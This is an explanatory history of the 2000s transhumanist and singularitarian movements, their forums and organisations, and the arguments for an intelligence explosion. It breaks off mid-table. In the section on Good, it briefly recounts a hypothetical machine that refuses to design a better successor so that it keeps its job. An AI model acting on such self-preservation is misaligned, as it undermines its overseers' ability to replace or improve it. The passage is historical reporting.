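# Transhumanists, singularitarians and their critics: the 2000s debate over radical technological change

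## Who were the transhumanists and singularitarians, and what did they expect?

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome limits such as ageing, disease and present levels of intelligence. In the 2000s a small movement argued for it, chiefly on mailing lists such as SL4 and blogs such as Overcoming Bias. Some of its members, who called themselves singularitarians, also expected machines to surpass human intelligence within decades. They thought that nearly everything else depended on how this happened, and they set out to bring it about. Physicists, computer and brain scientists, scholars who study science as a social activity, and writers on the left disputed almost every part of this, often in the same comment threads. The dispute was partly about whether and when anyone could build such machines, and partly about whether anyone should want them.

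### From the Extropians to the World Transhumanist Association

The word "transhumanism" is older than the movement. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) credits it to the biologist Julian Huxley and dates it to a 1927 book, though Huxley made it widely known through an essay published in 1957. Its present sense comes from Max More, a Briton who moved to California and changed his surname from O'Connor to remind himself always to improve. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, More repeats his 1990 definition, which covers philosophies of life that look to science and technology to speed up the evolution of intelligence beyond "its currently human form" and the limits that go with it.

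More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. They coined "extropy" as the opposite of entropy. More (1998), in *The Extropian Principles*, defined it as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement, and called Extropianism one "brand" of transhumanist thinking. The Observer (1995) found the Extropians to be a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers and libertarians, most of them American. There were not many of them. *The Extropian Creed* reports that the magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997. Their email list probably mattered more, since many people first met transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s. Its politics leaned strongly towards free markets, and More's principles at first included "spontaneous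 order", which he later replaced with "open society".

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the London School of Economics and later at Oxford, founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998 with the British utilitarian David Pearce. They wanted an organisation that was open to every political persuasion, more academically respectable, and free of the "cultishness" that critics saw in earlier gatherings. Its founding Declaration claimed that people who wish to extend their mental and physical capacities have a moral right to do so. It also warned of two possible tragedies: the loss of technology's benefits through needless prohibition, and the extinction of intelligent life through a disaster or war involving advanced technology. Bostrom later called the second danger existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

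A message that Bostrom sent to fellow transhumanists that April is more revealing than the Declaration. In that message, *Transhumanist Declaration*, Bostrom (1998) wrote that he used to tell people that we can and should use technology to overcome our biological limitations. He now preferred to say that technology will dramatically transform the human condition and that overcoming those limitations by rational methods is a good thing. The new version combined a forecast with a value judgement, and someone could accept the judgement but not the forecast, for example by agreeing that ending ageing would be good while thinking that nobody is about to achieve it.

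James Hughes, on the movement's left, argued in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) for a "democratic transhumanism" in which government would regulate new technologies for safety and make them available to everyone. The movement's best-known opponents in those years were conservatives such as Leon Kass, chairman of President Bush's Council on Bioethics, and Francis Fukuyama, who called transhumanism the world's most dangerous idea. Bostrom observed that these bioconservatives worried more that the technology would succeed than that it would fail.

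### Four technologies

The larger hopes rested on four technologies. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a machine able to learn and reason across the range of tasks that people can, unlike a chess program, which can only play chess. A superintelligence would be a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Bostrom conceded that early AI researchers had been too optimistic about dates, but he counted himself, with Marvin Minsky, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, among those who had given reasons for thinking human-level machines possible in the first half of the twenty-first century. Others expected them sooner. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, reported that the AI entrepreneur Peter Voss told a conference he expected such machines "almost certainly in less than 10 years" and quite likely in less than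 five, but none had been built by either date.

Molecular nanotechnology was Eric Drexler's proposal to build things atom by atom with programmable molecular machines, which he called assemblers. He first set it out at book length in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Coal and diamond contain the same kind of atom in different arrangements, and Drexler saw a similar difference between healthy and cancerous tissue. He argued that anyone who could control the arrangement could make almost anything cheaply, including vast arsenals. Most of the research called nanotechnology in the 2000s had little to do with this proposal.

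Uploading means copying the working structure of a brain into a computer so that the person, or a copy, runs there. Bostrom described three steps. First, researchers would scan the brain in great detail, perhaps by feeding thin slices of tissue into automated microscopes. They would then use the scan to reconstruct the network of neurons and combine it with computational models of each type of neuron. Finally, a powerful computer would run the whole structure. Transhumanists disagreed about whether the original person would survive the transfer or only leave a replica behind.

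Radical life extension meant attacking ageing itself and not only the diseases of old age. Cryonics was for people who expected to die before medicine got that far. Robert Ettinger launched it with *The Prospect of Immortality* (1962). He reasoned that chemical activity stops at low enough temperatures, so it should be possible to keep a body in liquid nitrogen until doctors can repair both the original cause of death and the damage from freezing. In the early years, two cryonics organisations went bankrupt and let their patients thaw, and it became widely known that ice crystals do massive damage to cells. By 2005 the Alcor Life Extension Foundation was using vitrification, a cooling method that does less damage to fine structure, but nobody has yet revived a patient.

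These hopes depended on one another. Cryonics patients would need something like Drexler's machines to repair them, and uploading might need such machines for the scan. Voss asked his audience to imagine AIs equal to 100,000 PhD scientists working on ageing day and night. An objection to one technology could therefore weaken the case for several, and anyone who thought AI would come first had a reason to work on little else. Bostrom, however, insisted that transhumanism did not depend on any such radical technology. He thought that genetic screening of embryos, drugs for memory and mood, prosthetics and closer links between people and computers were enough to change the human condition profoundly.

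### Three meanings of "Singularity"

In the broadest sense, the Singularity is a predicted period of technological change so fast or deep that life before it is a poor guide to life after it. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam used the word in roughly this way in 1958, when recalling a conversation with John von Neumann. Its meaning then drifted, and Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: What is the singularity?*, traced it from a mathematical function that goes to infinity, to the centre of a black hole, to a breakdown in our ability to understand the future, and back to infinities.

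Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In September 2007, he tried to sort out the meanings of "singularity" in "Three Major Singularity Schools", a post on the institute's blog (MIRI, 2007). For each school, he separated a modest core claim from a strong one.

The school of accelerating change, whose best-known advocate was Kurzweil, held that people underestimate future change because they expect about as much as they have seen in their own lifetimes, while advances in technology speed up later ones. The school's stronger claim was that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive.

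Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, represented the "event horizon" view, named after the boundary of a black hole past which an outside observer cannot see. Vinge had found that he could not write convincing stories about a future with minds greater than ours. On this view, human brains have produced all progress so far, and the future will be different in kind once something smarter takes over. In the strong version, people cannot predict that future at all, just as a person could not know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move without playing as well as Deep Blue.

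The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities could design even better machines. Yudkowsky, who put himself in this school, compared the strong version of the claim to a nuclear chain reaction. The outcome depends on how many further improvements of similar size each improvement triggers on average. If the average is 0.9, one improvement leads to 0.9 more, those lead to 0.81, and the series dies out after a total of ten, counting the first. If the average is 1.1, the fiftieth round is more than a hundred times the size of the original step, and growth continues until it meets a physical limit. Good's argument gives a reason to expect feedback but does not show whether the average is above or below 1.

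Yudkowsky wrote that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. His example was a forecast for 2099 based on Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing power doubles every eighteen months to two years. At one doubling every two years, computers in 2099 would be about 70 trillion times as powerful as those of 2007. But if the same curve yields machines smarter than people around the middle of the century, a believer in the event horizon must reject that figure, because nobody can guess what those machines will do. Believers in the explosion must also reject it, as too low, because the engineers would by then think at the speed of transistors and would not wait two years for the next doubling.

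The distinction also matters for judging evidence. The steady fall in the price of computing supports the idea of accelerating change, but it is only weak evidence about whether a machine could redesign itself. Transhumanists also did not have to believe in a Singularity of any kind. Bostrom reported that some thought one likely, while others thought AI would probably never bring very sudden change.

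### What made someone a singularitarian

Mark Plus coined the word "singularitarian" but did little with it. According to the Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky asked him for ownership of the word and redefined it "to involve activism". This activism is plain in the charter of the mailing list he announced in April 1999 for people who wanted to reach the Singularity "as fast as possible" (Yudkowsky 1999, *LIST: Singularitarians*). The list was an offshoot of the Extropians' list, where readers had complained that there was too little talk of what to do now, that nobody present had the means to do it, and that too many of the posts were bad. Yudkowsky excluded philosophy, ethics and whether a given future is desirable in principle; people could discuss those on the Extropians' list. He approved each member himself, but said he would relax his standards for "any random millionaire" who might be interested,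 because the movement had more brains than money.

On the first day of 2000, Yudkowsky followed this with a creed of sorts. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky 2000) defines a singularitarian as someone who thinks the creation of greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works towards it, rather than someone who merely believes a Singularity is possible or probable. The Singularity had to be a natural event that people cause with technology, not a prophecy or a moral destiny. It also had to benefit everyone. The definition therefore excludes anyone who expects the first uploaded person to win control of the world and wants to be that person, though it may include someone who expects the first AI project to win control, provided they are content for another singularitarian to build the AI.

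The two groups also had different timescales in mind. In *Defining "transhumanism", a new suggestion*, More wrote in 1998 of what people might do in "the next couple of centuries". Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* set a target date of 2010, with 2005 as a better one. He was in a hurry because some 150,000 people die every day, and because he believed that molecular nanotechnology would inevitably lead to a short, planetwide war unless superintelligence came first. He opposed any attempt to ban nanotechnology because he thought rogue states or terrorists would then develop it instead.

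The case for racing ahead also assumed that a superintelligence would be safer than a superweapon. The *Principles* offer little support for this beyond the remark that intelligence, at least, can have a conscience. Yudkowsky soon came to doubt that this was enough. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates his realisation that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality to between 2000 and 2003. The Singularity Institute, which he founded in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, already aimed to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI, and Friendly AI became its name for a self-improving machine whose goals stay beneficial to people. As the decade went on, "singularitarian" came to mean someone who worked to bring the Singularity about safely, though others, including Kurzweil, used the word without Yudkowsky's conditions.

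### Joy, nanotechnology and Kurzweil

Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, was alarmed by these ideas and brought them to a wider public. He met Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998 and came away with part of Kurzweil's next book, which prompted him to write *Why The Future Doesn't Need Us*, published by Wired (2000) in its April issue. Joy argued that nuclear weapons need rare materials and large plants, while genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would put mass destruction within reach of small groups that had only knowledge. The products of these technologies could also copy themselves, and a runaway replicator might consume the living world, a scenario that nanotechnologists called "gray goo". He expected computers a million times as powerful as those of 2000 by 2030, and moved rather quickly from that figure to intelligent robots. Defensive shields seemed to him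 as dangerous as the threats, so he called for "relinquishment", a limit on the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, and cited the American decision to give up biological weapons as a precedent. He admitted that inspectors would find it much harder to police technologies with so many commercial uses. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, shared the fears but rejected the remedy, arguing that abandoning a whole field would drive it underground, into less responsible hands. He thought it better to forgo specific things, such as machines able to replicate in a natural environment. Both men accepted the forecasts, which other critics disputed.

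Nanotechnology had become an official priority, with large state programmes such as the National Nanotechnology Initiative in the United States, and by 2005 worldwide research funding ran to billions of dollars. Little of the money went to anything like Drexler's assemblers, and mainstream researchers deliberately distanced themselves from him, but because both kinds of work were called nanotechnology, a discussion of public policy could shift to molecular factories and back. In the same year Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near*, whose case for accelerating progress made him the most prominent spokesman for the Singularity. He expected it before 2050, and LessWrong gives his date as 2045. He thought people would add so much computer intelligence to their own that they would in effect become the machines rather than be superseded by them. About 600 people attended the Singularity Institute's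 second annual summit, held in San Francisco in September 2007, where Kurzweil spoke by video link.

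## Where did the debate take place, and how did these communities work?

The Summits brought several hundred people together for a weekend, but the debate continued all year by email and in blog comments. Singularitarians did much of their writing on the mailing list SL4, the group blog Overcoming Bias and Michael Anissimov's blog Accelerating Future. People from the Singularity Institute (SIAI) ran or wrote for all three. The critics had their own blogs, and some people on each side read and commented on the other side's blogs.

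### SL4 and the shock levels

"SL4" stands for Shock Level Four, the top of a scale that Yudkowsky drew up in 1999. The scale ranks people by the most radical technology they can hear about calmly. "Shock" refers to "future shock", the writer Alvin Toffler's term for the distress people feel when too much changes too quickly.

| Level | What a person can take in stride | Yudkowsky's typical case |
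|---|---|---|
| 0 | The technology of everyday life | The average person |
| 1 | Virtual reality, living to a hundred | Programmers and early adopters |
| 2 | Medical immortality, travel between planets | Science-fiction fans |
| 3 | Molecular nanotechnology, human-level AI, uploading | Extropians and other transhumanists |
| 4 | The Singularity, superintelligence, the end of life as we know it | Singularitarians |

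He meant it partly as advice on persuasion. Someone still nervous about virtual reality could probably cope with medical immortality, one level up, but nanotechnology would only frighten them. The Foresight Institute, Drexler's organisation for promoting nanotechnology, also recommended the scale, in *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels*, as a tool of "memetic engineering", the deliberate wording of ideas so that they spread. It told readers that they had probably found their own level when the lower ones seemed boring and the higher ones flaky, and said it was not endorsing any level as correct.

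Yudkowsky complained that nearly everyone soon applied the scale to what fascinated them, when he had meant it to measure what no longer shocked them. By his measure, New Agers were at about minus three, because pyramids could still impress them. A later discussion on LessWrong, *Shock levels are point estimates*, raised a more serious problem. A former singularitarian wrote there that he could talk comfortably about the wildest scenario without believing it would happen, and that the only people who thought the higher levels were more correct were the people at those levels. The scale has no place for someone who understands uploading well but doubts it because of what she knows about neurons. A reader at level four might assume that she hadn't got used to the idea yet.

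The Extropians stood at level three, which partly explains why Yudkowsky wanted a separate list. In 1999 he still admired their list, where very clever people discussed spectacular machines, anarchocapitalist ethics and policy for the remote future, but that year he set up an invitation-only list for people who meant to act. In *Singularitarians policy*, Yudkowsky (1999) explained that the new list would have no "lurkers" or "posters", only singularitarians, and that he was thinking of sending the Extropians a weekly summary without names or proprietary ideas. The SL4 list followed, with its first message on 6 February 2000. Its members could largely take the technology for granted and ask what would follow from it. They argued most about whether AGI would be safe by default. Yudkowsky came to argue that it would not, and he convinced some of them.

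The SL4 list was busy but small. By August 2006 the message numbers in its archive had almost reached 16,000, or about 200 a month since the start. The list also had a chat room where, according to its own page, a dozen or more people were always present. The organisers scheduled chats in "Singularity Standard Time", the time in Atlanta, where Yudkowsky then lived. The room ran on the same machine as the Extropy Institute's chat room, and many of the same people used both. Several list members took part in the AI-box role-plays that Yudkowsky held in 2002 and 2005.

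### The removal of Richard Loosemore

Yudkowsky owned SL4 as well as writing for it, which mattered when a quarrel turned bitter. In the best-documented case, he fell out over a psychology experiment with Richard Loosemore, a cognitive scientist and AI researcher who disputed Yudkowsky's account of how minds work.

In 2006 Yudkowsky posted part of a book chapter on the biases that distort people's judgement of global risks. It described a study in which students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared about discrimination and social justice. They then judged whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of 142 students, 85 per cent chose the second answer. It cannot be the more probable one, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction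 fallacy. Each detail a forecaster adds can therefore make a story more convincing while making it less likely. SL4 members discussed whether this counted against predictions such as Kurzweil's.

Loosemore (2006), in *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy*, replied on 3 May that the students were not being stupid. He argued that in ordinary conversation, someone who hears the two options side by side takes the shorter one to mean "a bank teller and *not* a feminist". He accepted that the fallacy would count against any forecast that strictly required several things all to come true. But he thought it unfair to accuse the forecasters of the fallacy if they were offering several partly independent lines of argument.

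Yudkowsky told Loosemore that psychologists had repeatedly tested and rejected this reading of the Linda problem. Loosemore replied that he had discussed these issues for years with psychologists who shared his view. On August 25, Yudkowsky answered that Loosemore did not know which field they were talking about and should read the manual. The next day Loosemore reposted his old messages in a series of at least nine parts, *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (2006). Yudkowsky removed him from the list at about this time. Loosemore later said that the real reason was his proposal to ask an outside expert to settle the matter, while people at the institute blamed his conduct.

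Yudkowsky had the stronger argument about the experiment. In another study in the same chapter, one group of students estimated the chance of a flood in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and a separate group estimated the chance of a Californian earthquake that would cause such a flood. The second group gave the higher figure, although neither group had seen the other's question to compare with its own. Loosemore had to explain this result differently, and he admitted that he had not tested his explanation. But his point about forecasts was sound. If three independent routes to AGI each have a 20 per cent chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is under 1 per cent, but the chance that at least one does is 49 per cent. Which calculation applies depends on what the forecaster claimed. The members of SL4 could have gone on to discuss that, but one party to the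 dispute expelled the other.

### The Singularity Institute, its money and its Summits

SIAI began in July 2000, a few months after SL4, and for years it was hardly bigger than the list. It could not take donations until April 2001, when it received tax-exempt status. According to Timelines, its first large technical project was Flare, a programming language meant to help build a superhuman AI, which it launched in July 2001 and cancelled in 2003. In April 2003 Yudkowsky told the SL4 list that the institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers". He hoped to attract the programmers by writing a book about rationality.

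Tyler Emerson became the institute's director in March 2004, and Anissimov became advocacy director in April. In February 2005 the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, where it soon gained the support of Peter Thiel, the investor and co-founder of PayPal. Between 20 December 2005 and 19 February 2006, Thiel matched other people's donations up to $100,000. They gave the full amount, so the appeal raised $200,000. Thiel joined the board of advisers six days before the appeal closed, and he and his foundation remained important funders until 2015.

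These sums were small for an organisation that hoped to determine humanity's future. In 2009 it reported the theft of $118,803, more than Thiel's entire match. Edwin Evans and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn backed its next large appeal, in the winter of 2010–11, which had a limit of $125,000.

The institute's stated purpose also became more modest. In its tax filings up to 2006, its aim was to create a Friendly, self-improving AI. From 2007 it aimed to develop safe AGI and also to build a community of researchers, and that year it made the AI developer Ben Goertzel its director of research. By 2010 Goertzel was stepping down, and the stated aim was to develop the "theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI. In the 2013 version, the aim was only to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, though the institute kept the option of building such an intelligence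 "as necessary".

The institute used the Singularity Summits to reach people who would never subscribe to a mailing list. It held the first at Stanford University on 13 May 2006 and then one every year until 2012, in the Bay Area or New York. Bailey, who reported on the 2007 meeting for Reason magazine, found the programme more varied than the name suggests. Sam Adams of IBM described an attempt to build a machine with the abilities of a three-year-old, and Goertzel wanted to raise AI babies in the virtual world Second Life. But Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, questioned whether progress was accelerating at all, since world output and life expectancy had grown at a fairly steady rate for a century. Kurzweil answered that his claim was mainly about information technology, and that output figures don't measure how much better the products have become. James Hughes, the democratic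 transhumanist, suggested that if AIs were as dangerous as some speakers feared, perhaps only governments should own them, as with nuclear weapons.

Inviting people like Norvig probably helped the institute more than inviting another enthusiast would have. In December 2009, Norvig and Stuart Russell published the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard textbook in the field. It was the first edition to mention Friendly AI and cite Yudkowsky.

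### From Overcoming Bias to LessWrong

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute, started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006. The institute, which Bostrom directed at Oxford, sponsored the blog in its early years. An early version of the site listed 21 contributors, named in Timelines' *Timeline of the rationality community*. They included Bostrom and Yudkowsky, as well as Anders Sandberg and Hal Finney, both known from transhumanist circles. The list also included academics with no particular stake in the Singularity, such as the philosopher Michael Huemer and the economist Justin Wolfers. Hanson and Yudkowsky soon wrote most of the posts.

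The blog's official subject was why people misjudge evidence and how they might do better. This was relevant to superintelligence because nobody could run an experiment on a machine that did not exist. Any view of it rested on judgement, and psychologists had spent decades cataloguing how judgement goes wrong. Yudkowsky had already made this connection in the chapter that set off the quarrel with Loosemore, written for a volume on global catastrophes that Bostrom was co-editing. He also still had trouble recruiting. The book on rationality that he had promised SL4 in 2003 became a long series of blog posts, now known as the Sequences, which he finished in April 2009. The posts taught probability and bias first, and many readers had learned to argue in his terms by the time he came to AI.

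Readers could also disagree with Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias without subscribing to anything. His fellow author Hanson debated him there in November and December 2008 about how suddenly a superintelligence might arrive, and the institute later published the exchange as an ebook, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

By then Yudkowsky was preparing to leave Overcoming Bias. The domain name lesswrong.com was registered on 10 December 2008, and a test version of LessWrong was live by 26 February 2009. The site was meant to start with Yudkowsky's Overcoming Bias posts, but they had not yet been imported. Ordinary members could write posts from early March. At first, the site barred discussion of the Singularity Institute and Friendly AI. In its review of 2009, the institute nevertheless described LessWrong as a key place for recruitment and noted that many of its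 visiting fellows had first come across the institute there.

The new site handled disagreement differently from SL4. Readers voted comments up or down, and the software hid any comment that scored below minus three unless a reader clicked on it. Loosemore commented there too, and readers voted his comments down. He argued that a crowd that votes a dissenter out of sight is censoring him, as members of Congress would be if they shouted down a speaker. Others replied that anyone could still open the comments and that he was free to publish elsewhere. The votes did not depend only on loyalty to Yudkowsky. In one thread where readers voted Loosemore down, they welcomed the philosopher David Chalmers, even though he told them that Yudkowsky had misread his argument. But Chalmers was famous, and the argument under discussion was his own. An unknown critic had to win readers over before most of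 them would see his comments.

These communities did listen to some outside criticism. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, published a long post on LessWrong explaining why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the Singularity Institute to donors.

### Accelerating Future and the critics' blogs

Anissimov wrote for people who had not read the Sequences and were unlikely to. In *Accelerating Future*, David Wood (2008), a British technologist who shared many of Anissimov's hopes, recommended three of his posts that give a fair idea of their range. One was an introductory list of technologies that could greatly improve human life, another gently scolded the less careful advocates of the Singularity, and the third answered a sceptical article on molecular nanotechnology by the physicist Richard Jones. Jones's article had appeared in a special report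 on the Singularity from the engineers' institute IEEE, and Anissimov replied within weeks. Wood thought the reply refuted Jones step by step.

Answering critics was almost Anissimov's job. He was appointed SIAI's advocacy director in 2004 and became its media director in early 2009, though Timelines could not establish whether he worked there continuously. The blog was his own, and he could be more informal on it than the institute could, but it was often the first place a reader would have found singularitarians' answer to an objection.

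Jones named his blog, Soft Machines, after his 2004 book on nanotechnology. Dale Carrico, a rhetorician on the political left, wrote Amor Mundi, whose motto was about using technology to deepen democracy and democracy to make sure that technology benefits everyone. He was much ruder than Jones, but he let his opponents comment. In *From Future Shock to Future Fatigue*, Carrico (2008) described Anissimov as a welcome commenter with whom he regularly sparred, and was plainly less warm about Yudkowsky. The post discussed a complaint from a reader, Jim Fehlinger, that some futurists had begun to dismiss all science fiction as an "irrational" way to reason about the future. The language of bias had evidently spread from the futurists' blogs to the critics' blogs, and the critics disliked having it applied to them.

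Some of these exchanges were careful. On Amor Mundi, one defender of work on superintelligence numbered the points on which he thought he and Carrico differed and responded to each. One point was that Carrico thought superintelligent AI was less feasible than he did. The defender replied that his estimates were already more conservative than those of many transhumanists, because he had allowed for the history of AI and the mixed opinions of computer scientists. He would not lower them again without a new argument.

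The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) was the nearest thing to common ground. Bostrom and Hughes founded it in 2004, and Hughes ran it. It was transhumanist but had a strong interest in regulation and equality. It published people whom the Singularity Institute's circle found hard to tolerate, including Carrico and, after his removal from SL4, Loosemore.

### What became of the venues

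Members left the SL4 mailing list for the blogs. In March 2011 one member proposed formally closing the list, but few people responded either way. He then calculated that LessWrong was about a thousand times more active, gave up and unsubscribed, reporting that only spam had arrived since his last message. Former members blamed the list's decline on repetitive arguments and the inconvenience of subscribing. The archive survived, and Ngo (2021), in *SL4 in more legible format*, offered to pay for a more readable copy. A volunteer downloaded every message and combined them into a single file, but at 128 megabytes it crashed his browser.

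Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog, and he later moved it to the newsletter service Substack. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024. LessWrong declined in the mid-2010s until a group of members began to revive it in 2016. They opened a rebuilt version to the public in September 2017, and it has since been one of the main places where people argue about the dangers of AI.

SIAI gave up most of its public role within a few months. In December 2012 Singularity University, a teaching organisation Kurzweil had co-founded, announced it had bought the Summit, though it did not continue the old series. Anissimov left in January 2013 and turned increasingly to political writing, and Accelerating Future lost its place as the movement's popular outlet. In April the institute, by then called MIRI, said it would do less outreach and more mathematical research on Friendly AI. Three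 years later the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell, gave MIRI $500,000, five times what Thiel had put up in 2006. It did so despite "strong reservations" about the technical work it had reviewed.

The critics' venues changed less, perhaps because they had never depended on a movement. Jones was still writing on Soft Machines in the 2020s, though by then more often about innovation and industrial policy than nanotechnology. Hughes's institute was also still publishing.

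## Why did they expect an intelligence explosion?

Most members of SL4 agreed that machines would not stay at the human level for long once they reached it. They got the idea from three writers. In 1965 I. J. Good made the basic argument for an intelligence explosion, in 1993 Vernor Vinge predicted when it would happen, and in 1996 Yudkowsky expressed the argument in arithmetic. Kurzweil reached a similar conclusion from trends in computing. Their versions differ, but all depend on how much each gain in intelligence helps with making the next one, which none of these writers had measured.

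### Good's last invention

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

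Good also had to explain why anyone would pay for an ultraintelligent machine. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine only as clever as a person, because people already have an easier way of making human brains. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a waste of money, but thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. He gave no argument for that figure. To value the machine, he took an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world and multiplied it by a million, calling the result a "megakeynes". He admitted that the value might be negative.

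The philosopher David Chalmers, whom the organisers of the 2009 Singularity Summit had invited to speak, later set the argument out in steps. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

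1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, a much more cautious timetable than the singularitarians'. Each step also holds only if nothing stops intelligent systems from using their abilities. A nuclear war might stop them, or people might decide not to continue. Good had considered a version of this problem from a science-fiction story, in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it would lose its job. He replied that the machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

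Brain and computer scientists mostly disputed the first step. The third step is the explosion itself, and Good's reasoning does not quite establish it, because each machine can be better than the last without the series improving much overall. If the human designers score 100 on some scale, the first machine might score 10 points higher, the second add 5 points, the third 2.5, and so on. Each machine would design a better one, as Good said it would, but none would ever reach 120.

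### Vinge's thirty years

Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, predicted that the technical means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. Vinge knew that enthusiasts had been promising this for the previous thirty years, so he gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

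He based the window largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He also saw three possible routes besides AI. Large computer networks might "wake up", people might become superhumanly intelligent through closer links with their machines, or biologists might improve the brain itself. He suspected that linking people more closely with machines, which he called intelligence amplification, would be much easier than building a mind from scratch, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems.

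Vinge used an analogy to argue that change would be fast. Animals adapt to new problems, but often no faster than natural selection works, by letting the unfit die. People can imagine the results of different actions, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that a mind able to run such simulations much faster still would leave people as far behind as people have left other animals. He distinguished this from merely speeding up a human mind. A dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years might never reach a single human insight, and he thought most writers on superintelligence had imagined only a faster version of an existing mind.

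Unusually for a forecaster, Vinge described what people would see if he was wrong. At a 1992 workshop on thinking machines, a minority of the participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power. Most expected computers to match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe, in which case the machines might be short by a factor of ten billion. If so, Vinge wrote, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate its increasingly complex design, leaving some very powerful machines but no intelligence explosion. Processor clock speeds did nearly stop rising in the mid-2000s, but manufacturers kept adding power by putting more processors to work side by side.

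Vinge also held that nobody could prevent the Singularity. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic or military advantage that banning it would only ensure that someone else got it first. This argument concerns competition between states and firms, and it could be true of a technology that improved slowly.

### Yudkowsky's four years

Yudkowsky's 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity* contains the boldest version of the argument. He began by observing that computing speed doubles every two years. People do the work behind each doubling, so he restated this as a doubling every two *subjective* years, meaning two years as the designers experience them. He then supposed that AIs take over the design work when they reach human level.

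The first doubling takes them two years. They now think twice as fast, so they get through the next two subjective years of work in one calendar year. The one after that takes six months, then three months, then six weeks. The total is

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 4.

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. That November, Yudkowsky wrote on the Extropians' list that computer power "goes to infinity" four years after the researchers reach human equivalence, and that mathematicians call this a singularity.

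Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and points out that it is logically independent of Good's intelligence explosion, since machines could get faster without getting cleverer, or cleverer at a constant speed. But the two could combine. If each doubling of speed also made the machines 10 per cent more intelligent, speed and intelligence would both pass any finite level within the four years.

The series becomes hard to believe in its late steps. After twenty doublings the machines would be about a million times faster than at the start, and two minutes of the four years would remain. The next doubling would have to take one minute. In that minute the machines would have to design a new processor, and somebody or something would have to manufacture it and move the designers onto it. Faster minds would shorten the design work, but not the time a factory needs to make the chips.

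Hanson replied within the day, in two sentences, that computer power is not the same thing as smartness and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument to show that power doubles every two subjective years. The second point is more damaging, because computer power had doubled every two calendar years while designers thought at a constant speed and the industry spent more and more on them. Nobody had seen what happens when the designers speed up. Eugene Leitl, another member of the list, rejected even Yudkowsky's starting point, arguing that memory bandwidth was hardly rising and that hardware was already in a "saturation zone".

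Yudkowsky himself abandoned this version. The essay had implied a Singularity by 2021, and he later marked it obsolete. On his website he disowned everything he had written up to 2002 and said that the kind of Singularity he worked on "has little to do with Moore's Law".

### What the exponent means

One equation covers all of these cases. Let *I* stand for the intelligence of the best machines, and suppose that they do the work of improving themselves. Then

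d*I*/d*t* = *kI*<sup>*a*</sup>.

The left side is the rate at which intelligence grows. The constant *k* sets the initial pace. The exponent *a* is the strength of the feedback, meaning how much faster improvement goes when better machines are doing it. Doubling *I* multiplies the rate of improvement by 2<sup>*a*</sup>. With *a* = 0 there is no feedback, and a machine twice as intelligent makes progress no faster. With *a* = 0.5 it makes progress about 1.4 times as fast, with *a* = 1 twice as fast, and with *a* = 2 four times as fast.

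Take *I* = 1 at the start and *k* = 0.1 a year. The results are as follows.

| Exponent *a* | After 10 years | After 50 years | After 90 years |
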